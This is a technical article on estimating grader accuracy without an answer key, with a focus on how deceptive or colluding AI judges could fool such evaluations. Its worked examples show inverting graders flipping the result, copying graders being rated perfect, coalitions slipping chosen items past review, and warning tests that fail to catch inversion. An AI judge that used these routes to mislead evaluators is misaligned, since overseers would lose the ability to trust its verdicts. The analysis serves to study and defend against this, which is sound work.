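# Whether colluding or deceptive AI graders can reverse an evaluation that has no answer key

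## Grading graders without an answer key

Unsupervised evaluation estimates how accurate several graders are from their verdicts alone. A grader is any person, classifier or AI model that gives each item a verdict, such as pass or fail. An answer key, the list of correct verdicts, exists, but the evaluator does not have it. Estimation is possible because graders who can tell good items from bad ones agree with each other more often than graders who guess. However, the same verdicts would also fit if every correct answer were reversed, which would make the good graders bad and the bad graders good. To choose between these two interpretations, evaluators need an extra assumption, usually that most graders do better than chance. If graders coordinate, or are simply bad enough, that assumption may be false, and the evaluation can then rank the worst graders first.

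Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate the error rates of individual observers who compile a patient's record when the patient's "true" response is unknown. Crowdsourcing researchers later applied the method to paid workers who label data, and researchers now apply it to AI models that grade the work of other AI models.

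### Why the key is missing

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind AI chatbots, can score another model's answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes it as standard for open-ended work such as dialogue, summaries and code, because it is cheap and scales. It is also used in safety testing. In Petri, an auditing tool from the AI company Anthropic, LLM judges score conversations with a model under test and pass the most concerning ones to people.

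*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives two reasons correct answers may be missing: nobody has the time or money to produce them, or nobody is able to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents an example of the first at a software company whose technology chief had asked for output to double with AI. The volume of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Much of the remaining human review was approval without a comment.

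The second reason is scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) defines, following earlier work, as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The paper reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. In some fields, AI systems already outperform their supervisors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

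Even with an answer key, grades may be wrong. When experts re-marked leading physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they had to separate the model's real mistakes from correct answers that the grader had rejected and from questions whose reference solution was flawed.

### Three graders, a thousand items

Suppose three graders, A, B and C, each mark the same 1,000 items pass or fail, and 600 of the items deserve to pass. That share, 60%, is the prevalence of the pass label. Grader A passes 90% of the items that deserve to pass and fails 80% of those that deserve to fail. These are its accuracies on the two labels. Grader B's accuracies are 80% and 70%. Grader C is lenient, with accuracies of 75% and 50%.

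It helps to keep the two accuracies separate because a single overall figure can make a useless grader look good. If 99% of items deserve to pass, a grader that passes everything is right 99% of the time. Informedness corrects for this by adding the accuracies on the two labels and subtracting one. The grader that passes everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as chance. A scores 0.7, B 0.5 and C 0.25. A negative score means that a grader does worse than chance.

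Lopsided prevalence also causes practical problems. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 LLM evaluators that check for failures in a school AI service with millions of messages a month. The share of their flags that pointed to a real failure rose from 0.6% to 49% after the team revised the evaluators.

The table shows how many items received each combination of verdicts, assuming the graders err independently. The evaluator sees only the first two columns.

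| Verdicts of A, B, C | Items | Deserve pass | Deserve fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| pass, pass, pass | 336 | 324 | 12 |
| pass, pass, fail | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| pass, fail, pass | 109 | 81 | 28 |
| pass, fail, fail | 55 | 27 | 28 |
| fail, pass, pass | 84 | 36 | 48 |
| fail, pass, fail | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| fail, fail, pass | 121 | 9 | 112 |
| fail, fail, fail | 115 | 3 | 112 |

Taking a grader's verdicts at face value gives a wrong pass rate. C, for example, passes 650 items when only 600 deserve to pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this problem for a single AI judge and notes that an imperfect judge generally produces a biased pass rate. A majority vote gets 151 items wrong, more than the 140 that A gets wrong alone. When B and C pass an item and A fails it, A is right in 48 of 84 cases. An evaluator who knew the graders' accuracies would side with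 A in those cases, which is one reason to want to know them.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard route from the second column to the accuracies is the Dawid–Skene model. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, set it out in modern form. Each grader has a fixed table of probabilities, the confusion matrix, for giving each verdict when the correct verdict is pass and when it is fail. The correct verdicts themselves occur at fixed rates. The key assumption is conditional independence: among items with the same correct verdict, one grader's error tells the evaluator nothing about another's. The expected share of items with a given combination of verdicts is then a sum of two products,

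P(pass) × P(A's verdict | pass) × P(B's verdict | pass) × P(C's verdict | pass)
\+ P(fail) × P(A's verdict | fail) × P(B's verdict | fail) × P(C's verdict | fail).

For the combination pass, pass, fail, this comes to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 plus 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.12, which corresponds to the 120 items in the table. Estimation works backwards from the eight observed shares to the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each grader's two accuracies.

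Dawid and Skene did this with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answer key and estimating each grader's accuracy. The evaluator starts with a provisional key, such as the share of pass votes on each item, and works out how accurate each grader would be if that key were right. The evaluator then uses those accuracies to weight the graders' verdicts, which gives a better provisional key, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

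Both assumptions are open to doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues call conditional independence debatable, though they add that the model has proved very useful in practice. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) objects to the fixed error rates because some questions are harder than others. If every grader does worse on the hard questions, their errors are correlated, which also violates conditional independence. *AGORA* (2026) proposes another way to combine the scores of LLM judges and still uses the 1979 Dawid–Skene model as its comparison. It shows that when quality is a matter of degree, Dawid–Skene keeps an error that more items do not remove.

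### The swap, and how evaluators break the tie

Exchanging the headings of the table's last two columns gives an imagined key in which the 400 items that really deserve to fail deserve to pass. The counts in the second column do not change. Grader A now appears to be right on 20% of the passes and 10% of the fails, with an informedness of −0.7, and the other two graders' informedness also changes sign. Conditional independence holds as well as it did before. This second set of accuracies and prevalence is the mirror solution, and no number of further verdicts can rule it out. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. Here, three independent, informative graders make the accuracies identifiable except for the swap. With only two informative graders, less is identifiable. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows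 that, in a simpler model with one reliability per worker, the data fix only the product of the two reliabilities.

Confidence scores do not help detect a reversed evaluation. Ba and colleagues fit Dawid–Skene to panels of LLM judges and measure doubt about each item by the spread of the resulting probabilities. They point out that swapping the labels leaves this measure unchanged, so an evaluation that has reached the mirror solution has the same confidence scores as the correct one.

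Two solutions fit the data equally well, so choosing between them takes an outside assumption, and published methods differ in how strong an assumption they make. The strongest is that every grader beats chance on both labels, which *Unsupervised Crowdsourcing with Accuracy and Cost Guarantees* (2022) requires. A weaker one is that most graders beat chance. Ba and colleagues rely on something close to this when they choose the labelling that agrees better with the majority vote. The starting point of EM can have the same effect without a stated assumption, because a procedure that begins from vote shares tends to settle on the solution nearer the majority.

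Other methods assume only that graders are better than chance on average. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) picks the solution with the higher total label accuracy across the three graders, which amounts to assuming that their informedness has a positive sum. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* likewise assumes positive average reliability. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) applies the assumption to averages within groups of workers, so an individual can be arbitrarily inaccurate if the rest of the group compensates.

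Counting how many graders have positive or negative informedness can give the opposite answer to adding up their informedness. If two graders are at 0.1 and one is at −0.7, the count favours the true solution and the sum favours the mirror. If all three signs are reversed, the sum is right and the count is wrong. Neither rule is safer in general, because many weak bad graders can mislead the count and a few strong ones can mislead the sum.

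An evaluator may instead know that one particular grader is good. If A is a trusted specialist, the evaluator can reject any solution that puts A below chance. The evaluator has to know which grader is good. The guarantee in Ibrahim and colleagues requires a well-trained annotator somewhere in the pool, whom nobody has to identify, but it recovers each confusion matrix only up to a reordering of the labels. Knowing only that the pool contains an excellent grader doesn't determine the order of the labels if another grader is equally far below chance, because both solutions then contain an excellent grader.

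As a last resort, the evaluator can check the correct verdicts for some items by trusted means. These are called anchor items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two LLM classifiers with Dawid–Skene, started the estimation from 400 human labels, and set the model's prior assumptions to favour accurate classifiers. With only two classifiers, much of the result must depend on those labels and assumptions. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studies how best to use a small number of checked labels on a panel of noisy LLM judges, and finds that calibrating the whole panel usually works better than keeping only the judges that look most accurate.

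### Four ways to be a bad grader

A careless grader answers more or less at random. Its informedness is near zero, so it adds noise but hardly favours either solution. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* reports that studies of workers on crowdsourcing platforms found random answers at worst, not hostile ones. This makes the usual tie-breaking assumptions reasonable for paid human labellers, but it is not evidence about AI models.

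A grader can also do worse than chance without any intent to deceive. It may have read the marking scheme backwards, or it may reward a feature that happens to go with wrong answers. Its verdicts are still informative, and someone who knew about the fault could reverse them and use them. But each such grader threatens the tie-breaking assumption, because it counts against the true solution.

Other graders do better than chance but make errors on the same items. Ba and colleagues list reasons to expect this of LLM judges, including overlapping training text and similar safety policies. In the panels they examined, the majority verdict was wrong on about 19% of items in a test of hallucination detection and about 37% in a test of instruction following. A unanimous panel gets the lowest possible disagreement score whether it is right or wrong. These shared errors violate the assumption of conditional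 independence, even though every grader may be well above chance.

The deliberately misleading grader works out a verdict and then reports whatever suits its purpose. The simplest version is the inverting grader, which always reports the opposite of what it has worked out. From the verdicts alone, it looks the same as an honest grader with an equally negative informedness. Unlike the honest grader, a misleading one can change its behaviour by answering truthfully on items it takes to be anchors, lying only where that serves its purpose, or joining a coalition, a group of graders that follow a common plan. Some methods cannot represent an inverting grader. The risk score that Ba and colleagues propose uses a model that requires every grader to respond positively to the panel's consensus, so an inverting grader can appear only as one that barely responds.

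### Three ways for the estimate to fail

The three graders in the example are enough to produce each failure. If B and C invert all their verdicts while A stays honest, informedness is 0.7 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.25 for C. Two of the three graders are now below chance and the sum is −0.05, so an evaluator using either the count or the sum chooses the mirror solution. The evaluator concludes that B and C are the good graders, that A is far below chance and that 40% of the items deserve to pass. If the evaluator then decides each item by the estimated probabilities, 861 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, compared with 139 under the true solution. Inversion preserves conditional independence, so the model fits perfectly and a test of fit does not detect the problem.

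A different plan makes the estimate wrong without reversing it. Suppose B answers as before and C copies B on every item. The Dawid–Skene model does not account for copying, so it treats their perfect agreement as perfect accuracy and rates B and C at 100% on both labels. A, the best of the three, is rated at 76% and 59% because the estimate now measures A against B's verdicts. No grader has inverted its verdicts, and assuming that most graders beat chance, which is true here, does not prevent the error.

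In the third kind of failure, the estimate stays about right and the damage is limited to particular items. If all three graders agree to pass five particular items that deserve to fail, each grader's accuracy across all items that deserve to fail drops by at most 1.25 percentage points. The five are mixed in with the other unanimous passes, and about 96% of unanimous passes are correct, so the evaluator accepts the five with more confidence than almost anything else in the set.

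## Three independent graders and the two solutions that fit them

The thousand-item example uses eight equations, one for each combination of verdicts the three graders can give. Let P be the share of items that deserve to pass. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the accuracies of graders A, B and C on those items, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ their accuracies on items that deserve to fail. If the graders err independently, the share of items with a given combination is the sum of the two terms in its row.

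| Verdicts of A, B, C | Items that deserve to pass | Items that deserve to fail |
|---|---|---|
| pass, pass, pass | P x₁ x₂ x₃ | (1−P)(1−y₁)(1−y₂)(1−y₃) |
| pass, pass, fail | P x₁ x₂ (1−x₃) | (1−P)(1−y₁)(1−y₂) y₃ |
| pass, fail, pass | P x₁ (1−x₂) x₃ | (1−P)(1−y₁) y₂ (1−y₃) |
| pass, fail, fail | P x₁ (1−x₂)(1−x₃) | (1−P)(1−y₁) y₂ y₃ |
| fail, pass, pass | P (1−x₁) x₂ x₃ | (1−P) y₁ (1−y₂)(1−y₃) |
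| fail, pass, fail | P (1−x₁) x₂ (1−x₃) | (1−P) y₁ (1−y₂) y₃ |
| fail, fail, pass | P (1−x₁)(1−x₂) x₃ | (1−P) y₁ y₂ (1−y₃) |
| fail, fail, fail | P (1−x₁)(1−x₂)(1−x₃) | (1−P) y₁ y₂ y₃ |

### Why two graders are too few

The eight shares add up to one, so only seven can vary freely, which matches the number of unknowns. Two graders produce only four combinations, so only three shares can vary freely, but there are five unknowns.

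The example shows this shortage. A and B both pass 456 items, A alone passes 164, B alone passes 144, and both fail 236. The true accuracies produce these counts, but the counts would be the same if A were perfect, 620 items deserved to pass, and B were right on 74% of those items and 62% of the rest. They would also be the same if B were perfect, 600 items deserved to pass, and A were right on 76% of those items and 59% of the rest. Both alternatives satisfy conditional independence, because a perfect grader makes no errors that could correlate with the other grader's.

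Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect one to check them against. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, points out that the two problems are identical and applies the medical solutions to classifiers. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives a rule derived by the statisticians Hui and Walter: R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations with different prevalences, which is one population for three tests and two for two tests. An evaluator with only two graders could therefore use two batches of work with different pass rates, if each grader were equally accurate on both. The mirror solution would remain, since the evaluator could still swap the labels in both batches at once.

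Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a finite number of solutions. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It gives 15 equations in 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit the same data. This can happen because equations that multiply unknowns together can be partly redundant.

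Independence holds separately among the items that deserve to pass and among those that deserve to fail, so the equations need a term for each group. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, finds a related mistake in an earlier published solution for independent classifiers, which multiplied two classifiers' overall error rates to get the rate at which both are wrong. In the example, A is wrong on 14% of items and B on 24%, so this method predicts 33.6 joint errors per thousand items, but the actual number is 36.

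### The mirror solution, by substitution

Suppose we replace P with 1−P in any solution and, for each grader, replace x with 1−y and y with 1−x. In the top row of the table, the first term, P x₁ x₂ x₃, becomes the second, (1−P)(1−y₁)(1−y₂)(1−y₃), and the second becomes the first, so their sum doesn't change.

The same happens in every row. A pass verdict contributes x to the left-hand term and 1−y to the right-hand term, and the replacement swaps these factors. It also swaps the factors for a fail verdict, 1−x and y. The two terms in each row therefore trade places, and all eight totals stay the same. The argument works for any number of graders. Each grader's informedness, x + y − 1, becomes (1−y) + (1−x) − 1 = −(x + y − 1), so its sign reverses.

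Medical statisticians also encounter these two solutions. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* describes them as "mirror images" and calls the choice between them typically straightforward, since a laboratory that detects 90% of true cases is far more plausible than one with a 90% false-positive rate. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* likewise bases the choice on whether one believes the tests to be generally good or "generally catastrophically poor". A laboratory assay's track record can support the belief that it is generally good, but that belief is in doubt for a grader that might want to mislead.

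### Solving for the prevalence

Corrada-Emmanuel reduces the eight equations to a quadratic in P, using four numbers that the evaluator can compute from the verdicts. D₁₂ is the covariance of A and B, which is the share of items that both pass minus the product of their separate pass rates. D₁₃ and D₂₃ are the covariances of the other two pairs. T is the corresponding quantity for all three graders, which is the average, over all items, of the product of each grader's deviation from its own pass rate.

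Under conditional independence these numbers have a simple form, which *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also uses to recover the accuracies of three AI judges. With J for informedness,

D₁₂ = P(1−P) J₁ J₂, and likewise for the other pairs,
T = P(1−P)(1−2P) J₁ J₂ J₃.

Write D for the product D₁₂ D₁₃ D₂₃. The quadratic is then

(T² + 4D) P² − (T² + 4D) P + D = 0.

Its two roots always add up to one, because they are a prevalence P and its mirror, 1 − P. In the example, the covariances are 0.084, 0.042 and 0.030, and T is −0.0042. The equation reduces to P² − P + 0.24 = 0, with roots 0.6 and 0.4.

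Once the evaluator has chosen a root, the accuracies follow. The square of A's informedness, J₁, is D₁₂ D₁₃ divided by P(1−P) D₂₃, or 0.49, so J₁ is 0.7 or −0.7. The signs of the covariances show which graders' informedness has the same sign as A's, and the sign of T shows which set of signs goes with each prevalence. A's accuracy on the pass label is its pass rate plus (1−P) J₁, which is 0.62 + 0.28 = 0.9 with one root and 0.62 − 0.42 = 0.2 with the other.

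T is hard to estimate reliably from limited data, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues avoid three-way statistics altogether. If graders with the accuracies in the example marked a new random sample of 1,000 items, the estimate of T would have a standard error of about 0.0037, nearly as large as T itself. In roughly one in eight such samples, the estimate would have the wrong sign and put the prevalence estimate on the wrong side of one half, even if the evaluator knew that all three graders were good.

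### The general theorem

Kruskal proved a more general result in *Three-way arrays* (1977), and Allman, Matias and Rhodes translated it into a statement about hidden classes. Each grader has a table with one row for each possible correct verdict, and the row lists the probabilities of the verdicts the grader might give in that case. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. With r possible correct verdicts, three conditionally independent graders determine all the unknowns up to a renaming of the labels if their three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2. *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) states the same condition.

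For pass and fail, r is 2 and the ranks must add up to 6. Each grader's table has two rows, so its rank is at most 2, and all three tables must reach that maximum. A table has rank 2 if its two rows differ, which happens exactly when the grader's informedness is not zero. Three graders therefore just meet the condition, provided that none is at chance and both labels occur.

With three possible correct verdicts, the evaluator would have to choose among six solutions, one for each way of renaming the verdicts. Allman and colleagues also show that larger panels can meet Kruskal's condition if the evaluator bundles the graders into three groups. For example, five pass/fail graders are enough to separate three or four hidden categories.

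In their paper, they regard identification up to renaming as "largely enough for practical use". That is reasonable for a biologist sorting bacteria into groups, who can name the groups afterwards. It looks different when some graders may be hostile, because an evaluator who has sorted work into two groups still needs to know which one is the good work.

They also stress that exceptions to identifiability are vanishingly rare among all possible parameter values, so real data will almost never fall on one. But a grader can create an exception deliberately. If C answers at random, the evaluator has only two informative graders, and infinitely many solutions fit the data.

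### When each tie-breaking rule fails

Corrada-Emmanuel's sum rule is to choose the solution with the higher total accuracy. For each grader, x + y equals 1 + J, where J is the grader's informedness, so the total is 3 + (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) for the true solution and 3 − (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) for the mirror. The rule therefore picks the mirror exactly when J₁ + J₂ + J₃ is less than zero. When the sum is zero, the totals are equal and the rule cannot decide.

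The count rule picks the solution in which more graders beat chance. The mirror reverses every sign, so the rule fails exactly when more graders are below chance than above it. In each of the two trios below, one rule fails and the other works. Every grader in these trios is equally accurate on both labels, so its informedness is twice its accuracy minus one.

| Accuracies | Informedness | Sum | Graders above chance | Sum rule picks | Count rule picks |
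|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.9 | −0.1 | 2 of 3 | mirror | true solution |
| 0.95, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.7 | 1 of 3 | true solution | mirror |

In the upper row, a single inverting grader outweighs two honest ones. It can do so only because it is very good at the task, since it has to identify the right verdict 95% of the time to report the wrong one that often. In the lower row, two graders barely worse than chance outvote an excellent one, perhaps with no intent to deceive. In both rows, if half the items deserve to pass and the evaluator decides each item by the estimated probabilities, choosing the mirror solution gives the wrong verdict on 95% of items.

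An evaluator could apply both rules and treat different answers as a warning, which would flag both trios in the table. But two inverting graders of moderate skill can make both rules give the same wrong answer, as B and C did in the earlier example.

Corrada-Emmanuel's software documentation contains such a case. NTQR's *The Exact, Algebraic Solution for Error Independent Binary Classifiers* simulates three classifiers with informedness of −0.10, −0.54 and −0.55. The software returns both solutions, with prevalences of 45% and 55%. The sum rule would choose the mirror, because its six accuracies add up to 4.19 and the true ones to 1.81. The count rule would also choose the mirror. The notebook plots the true solution and presents it as showing that the method found one of the classifiers to be below 50%. That finding depends on knowing the simulated values, because the equations alone can't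 determine which solution is true.

Evaluators can also use outside knowledge of the prevalence to choose between the two solutions. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) gives the example of US tax records. People with incomes above $50,000 were the minority in the data, so the evaluator can reject the solution in which they are the majority.

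This method has an advantage over both rules when graders may be inverting their verdicts. If a grader reports the opposite of everything, both of its covariances change sign and so does T. The quadratic contains only T² and the product of all three covariances, so its coefficients stay the same. The two candidate prevalences are therefore the same however many graders invert their verdicts, and an evaluator who knows whether the true prevalence is above or below one half can choose correctly regardless of who is lying. The method doesn't help if the prevalence is close to one half, or if the evaluation was meant to find the pass rate.

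### Inversion leaves independence intact

Suppose the graders' private verdicts are conditionally independent given an item's correct label, and some graders report the opposite of their verdicts. If A does this and B doesn't, then among items that deserve to pass, the probability that A reports fail and B reports pass is the probability that both private verdicts were pass. That is still a product of one number for A and one for B. The same holds for every combination of reports and for items that deserve to fail, so the reports are conditionally independent too.

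The argument also holds for finite samples. Reversing one grader's verdicts changes the sign of their sample covariance with another grader's but not the size, so a covariance of zero stays at zero. A test of independence measures how far the data are from a product of separate terms, one for each grader. Inversion does not increase that distance, so no such test can detect it, however many graders there are.

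The inverting graders do not have to communicate about particular items. They need only a shared instruction to report the opposite of their private verdicts, which each can follow alone. If they pooled those verdicts before deciding what to report, their errors would become correlated, and an evaluator with a large enough panel might detect the correlation. Inverting separately is therefore both simpler than pooling and more dangerous to an evaluator who relies on independence.

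Little can be tested with exactly three graders, because fitting the seven unknowns uses all seven observations. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* notes that the degree of dependence among three judges cannot be worked out from their verdicts alone and has to come from another source, such as human labels.

In practice, people justify assuming independence by how they built or chose the graders. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a Nairobi study that used three tests, the minimum for a single population, assumes independence because the tests detect different antigens and antibodies. That is a sensible argument against shared mistakes, but it doesn't address whether a grader reports what it found.

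### The census experiment

Corrada-Emmanuel built classifiers to be independent and tested the method on the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey. The task was to label each person as employed or not employed. Four small neural networks of identical design were trained on different records, and each used three features that no other network used. Corrada-Emmanuel chose the division of features by randomly searching about 100 of the 200,200 possibilities. The networks then labelled 4,000 random test sets of 20,000 records each, at four prevalences.

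The correlation between errors, measured as a covariance, was on the order of 0.01 in all 4,000 evaluations. Two classifiers that were each 60% accurate and made identical errors would have a covariance of 0.24, so the networks were close to independent. Corrada-Emmanuel could verify this because the census data include the correct answers.

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* prints the counts from one evaluation by three of the networks. The evaluation covered 20,000 people, 2,000 of whom were not employed. The percentages below are calculated from those counts. "Majority vote" means treating the majority's verdict on each record as the answer key.

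| | Actual | Algebraic estimate | Majority vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share not employed | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Network 1: accuracy on not employed | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Network 1: accuracy on employed | 90% | 89% | 93% |
| Network 2: accuracy on not employed | 60% | 61% | 82% |
| Network 2: accuracy on employed | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Network 3: accuracy on not employed | 69% | 75% | 85% |
| Network 3: accuracy on employed | 71% | 71% | 78% |

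The algebraic estimate is within about one percentage point of the true value for everything except one of network 3's accuracies, which it overestimates by six points. Majority voting estimates the share of people not employed at nearly twice the true value and overestimates network 2's accuracy on that label by 22 points. Choosing the likelier label for each combination, according to the algebraic estimate, mislabels 1,720 records. Majority voting mislabels 3,003, more than the 2,000 that would be mislabelled by calling everyone employed.

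This is good evidence that the equations work when graders are nearly independent and most of them are competent. The experiment didn't test the choice between the two solutions in a hard case, because all three networks in the printed evaluation were well above chance. If any two of them had reported the opposite label each time, the quadratic would have returned the same two prevalences, 9% and 91%, and both the sum rule and the count rule would have picked 91%.

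The estimate also gets worse as graders share more errors. In a simulation from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the average error of the estimate made without labels rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as conditional dependence grew to 0.231. When the estimate also used human checks on a random 10% of items, its average error stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096.

### Irrational numbers as a warning

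Corrada-Emmanuel proposes a warning sign for correlated graders, based on the quadratic. In a finite test, the true prevalence is a ratio of whole numbers, such as 600/1,000. Solving the quadratic involves the square root of T² + 4D. If the graders are independent, that root must also be a ratio of whole numbers, because it equals P(1−P) J₁ J₂ J₃ apart from its sign. In the thousand-item example, the root is √0.000441, which is exactly 0.021. If the root is instead irrational, the graders' errors cannot have been independent on that test.

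The theorem is correct, but its definition of "independent" is unusually strict. The correlation between errors must be exactly zero in the sample, for each pair of graders and for all three together, on each label. Graders whose errors are independent in the ordinary sense, like separate coin tosses, seldom meet this condition. Suppose A passes 541 of the 600 items that deserve to pass, and B passes 480. Zero correlation would require both of them to pass 432.8 of those items, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number. If 601 items deserved to pass, exact independence would be impossible unless at least one grader in each pair passed all of them or none, because 601 is prime.

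One changed verdict can trigger the warning. If C fails a single item that all three graders had passed, the number under the root becomes 0.000432151696, whose square root is irrational, yet the prevalence estimate moves only from 60% to about 60.3%. Corrada-Emmanuel reports irrational estimates in all the census experiments, although those networks were nearly independent and the estimates were useful. Because the warning went off in every experiment, it could not help an evaluator decide which evaluations to distrust.

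The warning can also fail to appear when the problem is serious. In the earlier example where C copies every verdict of B, T² + 4D is 0.007056, whose square root is exactly 0.084. The estimated prevalence is 60%, a rational number, and B and C appear to be 100% accurate. Whenever two graders always agree, the solution takes their verdicts as the answer key, so every estimate is a ratio of counts and therefore rational. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that a rational estimate does not prove independence and connects such cases with graders who perform at random, but B and C are both well above chance here. Inversion does not trigger the warning either, because it does not change T² or D.

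*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* had already called irrational estimates "interesting theoretically but not as practical". Its preferred signs of trouble are cruder: equations with no solution, solutions that are complex numbers, and estimates below 0% or above 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel used these signs to discard unsuitable trios of classifiers on three standard datasets, then filtered the rest further. The remaining estimates were sometimes accurate to about 1%, but even small correlations still caused difficulty.

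The cruder signs do detect some violations of independence. Independent, informative graders always have a positive D, so a negative D shows that something is wrong and leads to an impossible prevalence. But graders that invert their answers cannot make D negative, because however many of the three invert, either two covariances change sign or none do. Evaluators who want an alarm that does not assume independence need one based on logical consistency, such as the one in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024).

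Corrada-Emmanuel also identifies "blind spots" where slight correlations between graders badly distort the estimate. The distortion from a correlation between two graders is inversely proportional to the gap between the third grader's accuracy on a label and the rate at which it gives that label to all items. For the pass label, that gap is (1−P) times the third grader's informedness. Two graders who share errors therefore distort the estimate most when the third is honest but barely better than chance.

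## A coalition inside a covariance-based ranking

Three graders give the evaluator just enough data to solve the equations, but none to check them. Ten graders give 45 pairwise covariances. If the graders' errors are independent, one number per grader explains all 45, so the evaluator can use the extra data as a check. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) use this extra data to rank graders without an answer key. They also analyze what happens when some graders form a cartel, their name for a coalition that aims at its own answer key.

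### A table of products

Parisi and colleagues code a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. If graders i and j err independently, their covariance is

q_ij = 4P(1−P) J_i J_j,

where P is the prevalence and J is informedness. This is the earlier formula for D₁₂ multiplied by four, because the two codes are now two units apart instead of one. For A, B and C in the thousand-item example, the covariances form this table, or matrix:

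| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 0.336 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.336 | – | 0.120 |
| C | 0.168 | 0.120 | – |

Every entry in the matrix is 0.96 times the product of two graders' informedness values, which are 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. A matrix has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. Each row is then a multiple of every other row. A matrix of rank two is the sum of two such tables and cannot be written as a single one.

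Each diagonal entry in the covariance matrix is a grader's variance, which does not follow the pattern, so the evaluator replaces it with the value that would. For A, that is 0.336 × 0.168 / 0.120 = 0.4704, or 0.96 × 0.7². In a larger panel, different pairs of graders give slightly different values for the same diagonal entry. Parisi and colleagues reconcile them by taking logarithms, which turns the products into sums, and fitting the resulting linear equations by least squares. They leave out any covariance within two standard errors of zero.

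The evaluator then computes the matrix's leading eigenvector. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the matrix, gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue, and in a rank-one matrix all the other eigenvalues are zero. For A, B and C, multiplying the matrix by the list 0.7, 0.5, 0.25 gives that list times 0.7704. The evaluator recovers the list only up to a constant factor, but that is enough to sort the graders. Sampling error in the list shrinks as the number of items or the eigenvalue grows, so a panel with many informative graders gives a steadier ranking.

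The same entries can serve as voting weights. The "Spectral Meta-Learner" of Parisi and colleagues multiplies each grader's +1 or −1 by that grader's entry, adds up the results and passes the item if the total is positive. A grader that guesses gets a weight near zero, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its verdicts count in reverse. The rule approximates the best weighting when all graders are close to chance, but it gives too little weight to a very accurate grader.

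### The undetermined sign

If a list is an eigenvector, so is the list with every sign reversed. One list ranks the graders from best to worst and the other from worst to best, which is the mirror solution again. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing between them by assuming, for example, that most graders are better than random.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, formally require that more than half of the graders have positive informedness. They say this assumption "or a variant thereof is needed". They also extend the ranking to estimate each grader's two accuracies, first when the prevalence is known, as it may be for a disease, and then when it is not.

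One of their methods for estimating an unknown prevalence uses the three-way statistic T. They note that the list of numbers behind T, unlike the eigenvector, has no sign ambiguity. But the mirror solution gives the same T, so the method still needs the assumption about the majority to determine which graders are good.

### A cartel with its own answer key

In the model of Parisi and colleagues, honest graders try to report the truth and make independent errors. Cartel members try to match a different list of verdicts, the target, and depart from it independently of each other. Let K be a member's informedness measured against the target, and let c be the informedness of the target measured against the truth. A target identical to the truth has c = 1, an unrelated one has c = 0 and an exact opposite has c = −1. The covariances, which Parisi and colleagues state as Lemma 2, are:

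- two honest graders: 4P(1−P) J_i J_j
- an honest grader and a member: 4P(1−P) J_i c K_j
- two members: 4P(1−P) K_i K_j

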